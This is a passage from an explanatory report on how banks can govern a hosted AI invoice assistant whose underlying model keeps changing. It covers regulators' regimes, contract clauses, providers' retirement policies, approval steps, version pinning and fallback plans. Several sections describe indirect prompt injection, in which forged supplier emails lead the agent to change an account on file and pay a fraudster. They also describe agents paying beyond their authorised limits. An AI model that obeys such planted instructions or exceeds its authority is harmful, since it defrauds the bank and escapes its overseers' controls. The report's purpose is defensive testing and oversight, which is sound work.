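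An ordinary model update is not an incident, so a supplier could agree to that request and still change the model without notice. The profile is more useful on testing, because it lists both direct and indirect prompt injection as security risks and recommends adversarial tests for them. That makes it relevant to organisations outside bank supervision, such as retailers and hospitals. NIST's more general playbook for AI risk advises organisations to set out change management requirements and ensure their policies cover third-party systems.

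### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that looks for signs of disease in scans. A manufacturer that significantly changes such software may need new authorisation from the FDA. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to avoid some of these repeat applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's final guidance on plans for AI devices followed in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

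1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the software to handle images from a new scanner.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against set criteria and release the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

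The manufacturer can then make any change that fits the plan without submitting a new application. If an update fails the plan's tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The update procedures should also cover how users will learn about a change.

This arrangement works because the company that writes the plan also makes the changes. A bank using a hosted model doesn't know what the provider will change, so in the first part it could only describe a broad category, such as a newer version from the same provider with the same tools and system prompt. The third part would also be weak, because the bank would have to judge the likely effects from whatever the provider published.

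The bank could write much of the second part by deciding in advance which tests a new version must pass and what results it would accept. As with Canada's guideline, the bank could apply those tests before a change of weights only if it used a pinned version. With an alias, the plan could specify when to stop the assistant, but it couldn't prevent an unapproved change from taking effect.

Under such a plan, the bank should compare each version with the one it originally approved, because small falls in accuracy can add up. If it compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a fall of one percentage point in the share of emails matched to the right invoice, accuracy could drop from 95% to 90% over five updates without breaching the limit. Even with a fixed baseline, detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take about 8,100 emails per version under the formula for independent samples,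 so a small bank might have to accept a wider limit.

A fuller version of the FDA's approach would require the provider to describe the range of changes it might make under one model name, test each update against agreed limits, and give the model a new name if a change falls outside that range. The bank would still have to test its own assistant.

### How the regimes compare

None of these regimes gives a bank the right to advance notice of every model update. DORA comes closest through its contract terms, but only for important functions and only if the update could affect the agreed service levels. Canada's guideline has the clearest triggers for a new review, but it puts the whole burden on institutions, which may not know that a model has changed.

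| Regime | Who carries the duty | What triggers a new review | Is notice of a change required? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | The financial firm, with direct oversight of critical providers | A major change to the firm's systems or processes | For critical or important functions, if the change could materially affect agreed service levels | In force since January 2025 |
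| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The model provider | Changes that make the documentation out of date | No advance notice, but the provider must update its documentation | Act's duties in force for new models since August 2025; code voluntary |
| UK SS1/23 | The bank | Scheduled revalidation, or problems found in monitoring | No | In effect since May 2024 |
| UK critical third parties | The designated supplier, while banks keep their own duties | The supplier must assess each change to a systemic service | No general notice of model updates, but suppliers must report major incidents | In force, with four suppliers designated |
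| Canada's E-23 | The financial institution | A change to the model or its data, a breach of limits, or a scheduled date | No | New version published, in effect from May 2027 |
| Singapore's MAS guidelines | The financial institution | Set through its own monitoring and change management | No duty on providers | Issued, with phases starting in October 2027 and ending in October 2028 |
| MindForge handbook | The financial institution, voluntarily | Periodic reassessment, or use beyond the original scope | No duty on providers | Available |
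| NIST AI 600-1 | Any organisation that adopts it | Set by the organisation | No, though it suggests asking for notice of serious incidents | Available |
| FDA change control plan | The device manufacturer | A significant change outside the authorised plan | The plan should explain how users will learn of updates | Available for medical devices |

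## How should a contract and an approval process treat a model that keeps changing?

A bank that wants advance notice of every model update has to negotiate for it, since no regulator guarantees it. Lawyers have proposed contract clauses that require such notice, and model providers' published policies grant part of what the lawyers ask for. The bank has to cover the rest with its own tests and approval process.

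### The clauses that lawyers propose

A guide in Solicitors Journal for lawyers who advise financial firms proposes giving customers three rights when a supplier changes its model. The customer would get a minimum period of notice and a staging environment, which is a separate copy of the service for testing the new version away from live work. The customer could also defer the switch if the new version presents an unacceptable risk.

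These rights depend on each other. If the provider announced a June update but gave the bank no way to test it, the bank would know little more than the date of the change. If the bank could test the new version but not defer it, its only option after a failed test would be to switch off the invoice assistant. A right to defer also requires the provider to keep the old version running, so the bank would want the contract to name a pinned version and state how long the provider will serve it, perhaps 12 months.

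Solicitors Journal also recommends that suppliers report material failures of a model, wrong outputs that have reached the customer's work, suspected leaks of customer data, and changes to AI tools or oversight that could affect quality or risk. The deadlines should leave the customer time to meet its own duty to report to regulators. An ordinary security clause might not cover many of these events. A law firm's article in the National Law Review points out that an agent can alter records or make an unauthorised payment without anyone breaking into a system, so the usual monitoring may not detect it. The article suggests an AI addendum to the contract that also covers companies further down the supply chain and cooperation with investigations.

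For information on safety tests, Solicitors Journal recommends asking for validation summaries and monitoring results, since suppliers will resist handing over their algorithms. The most useful summary for the bank would give the number of indirect injection attacks tried on the version the bank is about to receive and the percentage that succeeded.

Mayer Brown concentrates on what an agent may do, and presents its proposals as the firm's own views and not as OCC requirements. Its contracts would include a "delegation of authority", which lists what the provider may and may not do through its agents, and triggers that oblige an agent to stop and ask a person. In the firm's example, a customer service agent may answer questions about accounts and book appointments, but may not waive fees or issue refunds. For the invoice assistant, the limits might read:

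- It may pay an open invoice to the account on file, up to £10,000 per invoice and £50,000 per day.
- It must ask a clerk if two open invoices match an email, or if the amount differs from the ledger.
- It may not change supplier records, or sign or renew a contract.

The bank can test each of these limits, for example by submitting an invoice for £10,001 or a forged email that asks for a change of account, and checking whether the payment software refuses. Mayer Brown accepts that the parties may limit remedies to serious breaches, but in higher-risk uses it would still require the provider to report every action outside the limits. A payment £12 over the limit causes little loss, but it shows that the software can exceed the limit.

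Both sets of proposals fit a vendor that runs the agent better than a company that supplies only the model. A model provider doesn't know which invoices the bank owes, so it can't sensibly promise to respect the bank's payment limits. Those limits belong in the bank's own software and approval records. If the bank bought finished invoice software, the limits would go into the vendor's contract, but the vendor might have little protection from its model provider to pass on. Solicitors Journal warns that providers of the most advanced models often disclaim liability for inaccurate output. It advises customers to ask for the vendor's terms with the model provider, and to refuse a contract that gives them less protection than the vendor has.

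### What providers and resellers publish

The published policies deal mainly with retirement, when a version stops working. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that preview models may get only about two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after launch. Google's *Gemini deprecations*, as updated in June 2026, promised "advance notice" but did not specify how much.

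Many banks buy models through a cloud company, whose dates may differ from the model developer's. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched since 7 September 2026 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Microsoft has a similar service called Foundry, and Google Cloud sells Google's models to businesses separately from the Gemini API. Databricks, a data company that resells models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives 30 or 90 days' notice.

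| Seller | Notice before retirement | How long a version lasts | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, with shorter periods for variants and previews | No stated minimum | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Usually at least a year, on tentative dates | Requests fail |
| Google, Gemini API | No stated minimum | Until the listed date at the earliest | Requests fail |
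| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version is out | 12 to 16 months for recent main Gemini versions | Requests fail |
| AWS Bedrock | Six months for most models, 45 days for others | Until a date on the model card, where there is one | Requests fail, with no automatic move |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days, with the date set at launch | Usually 18 months | The service upgrades or stops, depending on the type of deployment and the customer's setting |

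Most of these promises have exceptions. OpenAI may shorten the notice for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency on similar grounds. AWS's service terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let it change or discontinue any model on Bedrock "at any time with notice". Anthropic lists no such exception in its retirement policy, but a government order still led it to suspend Claude Fable 5.

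A provider may also give less notice than its policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. These appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice, but their users got three. The announcement gives no reason. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Users of GPT-5 got six months.

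Providers can change their deprecation policies. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date. The current edition gives 60 days' notice and a tentative date. The summer 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised as much notice as reasonably possible if safety or compliance forced an early retirement, but OpenAI has since removed that sentence. A bank that plans around a published notice period should have that period written into its contract.

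Providers have a practical reason to resist long commitments to keep a model available. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of doing so rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Some sellers will extend access for a price. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity to some customers, and AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* describes an extended access period when users should expect to pay more.

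### What to do when the provider refuses a clause

Large customers may negotiate better terms than these. The table assumes a bank that has to accept the published ones.

| Proposed clause | What the bank can usually get | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a version change | Notice before a version retires | Pin the version and check its retirement date automatically |
| Test environment | Old and new versions on sale at the same time | Run a second copy of the assistant with no access to real payments |
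| Right to defer | Delay until the old version retires | Start testing when a new version is released |
| Pinned version for a stated period | Often a year to 18 months, with exceptions | Pay for longer access, or run an open-weight model itself |
| Incident reports | Whatever the provider chooses to publish | Run change tests and watch for refused payments |
| Information on safety tests | Published system cards | Attack its own assistant with forged emails |
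| Limits on the agent's authority | Little, from a company that supplies only the model | Enforce the limits in the payment software |

The bank does best on the test environment, because it can usually call the new version by name while the old one still runs. The overlap may be short. Microsoft makes a replacement available about 90 days before the old version retires, but customers who reserve capacity in a particular region may have only about 30 days to test it there. The bank also can't try out a new filter or a change to the serving software before it takes effect. Microsoft comes closest to a promise on this point, stating that the weights of a generally available model are fixed and that its security patches don't affect outputs, though a customer would have to trust or test the second claim.

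An open-weight model on the bank's own servers would give the bank the strongest right to defer changes, since no provider could alter or withdraw its copy. But the bank would have to run and secure the model itself, and the small open-weight models that Zhao and colleagues tested were easy to fool.

A short program could check models' retirement dates every morning, since OpenAI and Microsoft both publish them in a form that software can read. Emails are less dependable. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its Claude API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them.

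A provider can also withdraw a feature that the bank's tests rely on. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects the settings that control randomness, and its newer models already didn't accept unusual values for them. The test that uses nearly tied tokens to detect model changes needs random sampling switched off, so a bank can no longer run it in that form on those models.

### An approval process for the invoice assistant

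The scheme in the next table is an example, not one that any regulator or provider prescribes. A bank with weaker payment controls would need a stricter scheme.

| Change | Trigger | Tests | Approver | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving or filter change | A provider's announcement, a change-test alarm or a jump in refused payments | A short regression test, and a sample of forged emails | The payments manager, who decides whether to continue | The assistant prepares payments and a clerk sends them |
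| New version of the same model | A release, or a retirement notice for the old version | Full regression tests, with old and new attacks on both versions | The payments manager and the security team | The old version, until it retires |
| New tools or data | A request from staff, or a supplier's change to a tool | Attacks through the new source, aimed at every tool | The security team and the owner of the new system | The assistant without the new tool or data |
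| Replacement by another model | A suspension, the end of a contract or a decision to switch | All the tests for a new version, with fresh prompts and checks on the provider | The bank's risk committee | An approved second model, or clerks |

The bank will often learn of a serving or filter change only after it happens, so the payments manager can't approve it in advance. Instead, she decides whether the assistant keeps its authority while staff investigate. If nobody can explain an alarm, the bank should treat the model as a new version and run the full tests. Any engineer on duty should be able to stop the assistant, but only the approvers should be able to restart it.

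New tools and data may get less attention than they deserve because no provider announces them. If the assistant gained a tool for updating supplier records, a forged email could get it to change the account on file and then pay the invoice. The payment software would still pass all its old tests, and testing each tool alone would miss the problem, so the table calls for attacks aimed at every tool. Mayer Brown also says any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy should go through change control.

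Some events belong in two rows. When a filter flags a request and Anthropic's software redirects it from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a different model processes the email. The bank should apply the stricter row and test Opus 4.8 as a replacement before it lets redirected requests lead to payments. It should also make one change at a time where it can. If a new model and a new tool go live together and the assistant starts making mistakes, the bank won't know which to remove.

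A real retirement shows how tight the schedule can be. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later and with the Christmas holidays in between. A bank whose assistant ran on that model might divide the time as follows:

1. In the first week, staff confirm the date for the platform they use and save the old model's answers to the full set of tests. They can't collect those answers after the model retires.
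2. In the next three weeks, they run the regression and injection tests on the replacement, Claude Opus 5.5.
3. For two weeks, they adjust the system prompt and repeat the tests. They include the injection tests, because a prompt rewritten to fix one problem may make the model easier to fool.
4. For about ten days, the new version reads copies of live emails with its payment tool disconnected, and staff compare its proposed payments with the real ones.
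5. In the remaining days, the approvers decide, and the bank moves a tenth of its invoices to the new version before it moves the rest.

This plan leaves no time for a second attempt. If the new version failed in the third step, the bank would probably have clerks sending the payments on 22 January. If the bank had started in September, when Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, it would have had four months.

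### Pinning or updating

A pinned version behaves more predictably than an alias, and the bank's test results stay relevant for longer. OpenAI updated its `chat-latest` alias on 7 October 2026 to follow the newest model in ChatGPT, and recommends the GPT-6 models for production work instead. A model's name doesn't always show whether the version is fixed. In Google Cloud's list from mid-2026, `gemini-2.5-pro` was both a stable version and an alias that Google updated automatically.

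A bank that stays on one version misses improvements. In coding, attacks succeeded far less often against Anthropic's Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, so a customer that stayed on the older version kept a weaker defence. Staying on one version also gives attackers more time to practise. A fraudster can often rent the same model, test attacks on it for months and keep using whatever works until the bank changes version. But updating can also make things worse. Anthropic itself judged Opus 4.8 less robust than its predecessor.

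A rough calculation can help with the timing. Let N be the number of forged emails a month, r₁ and r₂ the shares that succeed against the old and new versions, and L the average loss from each success. Then

monthly cost of waiting = N × (r₁ − r₂) × L.

With 50 forged emails a month, success rates of 2% and 0.5%, and an average loss of £8,000, waiting costs £6,000 a month. An early update that cost the bank £15,000 in extra testing would pay for itself in two and a half months. These figures are invented, and a bank would rarely know its own rates so precisely. If the payment software blocks nearly every fraudulent payment, L is close to zero, and the bank can safely wait much longer. Strong controls outside the model therefore also give the bank more freedom over when to update.

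Waiting can also avoid a migration. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by December it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A bank that moved in the summer may have to move again sooner than one that waited, though waiting left less time to test. The recommended replacement may be a poor choice for a payment system. In June 2026, Google directed users of the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it had shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro after less than four months.

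For the invoice assistant, the best policy is probably to pin a version, test each new release when it comes out, and switch once a release passes. The bank should switch sooner if its tests show that the old version is much easier to fool and the payment software wouldn't contain the damage. It should also set its own deadline for switching, perhaps three months before the old version's expected retirement.

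The bank also has to decide what happens if it misses the date. On Microsoft's standard deployments, a customer can choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, only when the old version retires, or never automatically, in which case the service stops. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. The bank should let the service stop for an assistant that can start payments, because an unapproved model could otherwise begin reading forged emails overnight. It could let an assistant that only drafts replies upgrade automatically with little risk. Microsoft doesn't extend retirement dates. Google Cloud has at least once, when it gave an image model five more months (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*), but a bank can't plan on that.

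### Exit and shared suppliers

A bank can leave a provider quickly only if it already has a replacement ready. Solicitors Journal recommends that contracts give the departing customer its prompts, workflow settings, test sets and documentation, and require the supplier to keep records of the AI's decisions for a period afterwards. A bank that built its own assistant should already have most of this, unless it stored it with the provider. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its model-testing tool and its store of reusable prompts. The bank should keep its own copies of its prompts, forged emails and test results.

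Moving to another model takes work. According to a summary of Microsoft's migration advice on news.baeke.info (2026), a replacement can change the format of answers, leave out data fields or make tool calls in a different order without causing a crash. The bank also needs forged emails adapted to the new model for injection testing, so keeping a second model ready could roughly double that testing work.

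The second model also needs regular use. Once a model on Bedrock enters its notice period, AWS may cut off customers who haven't used it for 15 days. Databricks keeps a retiring model available only to customers who used it in the 30 days before the announcement. A bank that tested its backup in January and left it idle might be unable to switch it on in June. Sending a small share of supplier emails through the second model every week, with a clerk approving the payments, would keep access open and show whether the model still works.

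Two contracts don't always mean two independent suppliers. Anthropic's models are available through its own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is available on Amazon Bedrock, but OpenAI's retirement terms still apply there, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. The table shows which failures each kind of backup would cover.

| Failure | Same model on another cloud | Another company's model on the same cloud | Another company's model on another cloud |
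|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud service goes down | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The provider retires the version | Sometimes, if the other cloud keeps it longer | Covered | Covered |
| A government order suspends the model | Not covered | Covered, unless the order names both models | Covered, unless the order names both models |
| The model provider cuts off the bank | Only if the provider lets the cloud company keep serving it | Covered | Covered |

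Sellers can retire the same model months apart. OpenAI will shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, along with customers' fine-tuned copies, in January 2027. Microsoft plans to serve its own customers' fine-tuned copies of that version until October 2027.

Shared models are harder to spot inside other companies' products. If the bank replaced its assistant with invoice software from a vendor, the software might send supplier emails to the provider the bank had just left. The bank should ask each vendor which model, version and cloud its product uses, and require notice if any of these changes. Solicitors Journal adds that if a supplier uses AI both to do the work and to check it, the customer can't assume the check is independent.

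A second model from a different company protects the bank against an outage or a cancelled contract, but it may act on the same forged email as the first. Attacks in Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark worked on several models. The bank would need to run the same attacks on both of its models to learn how much the second one protects against fraud.

The last fallback is for people to do the work by hand. Solicitors Journal asks whether a supplier can keep the service going within agreed limits while its AI is offline, and the bank should check whether it could do the same. If 300 invoices arrive each day and a clerk can process 60 by hand, the bank would need five clerks for nearly three weeks to cover a suspension as long as Fable 5's. The clerks would need access to the payment system and recent practice in using it without the assistant.
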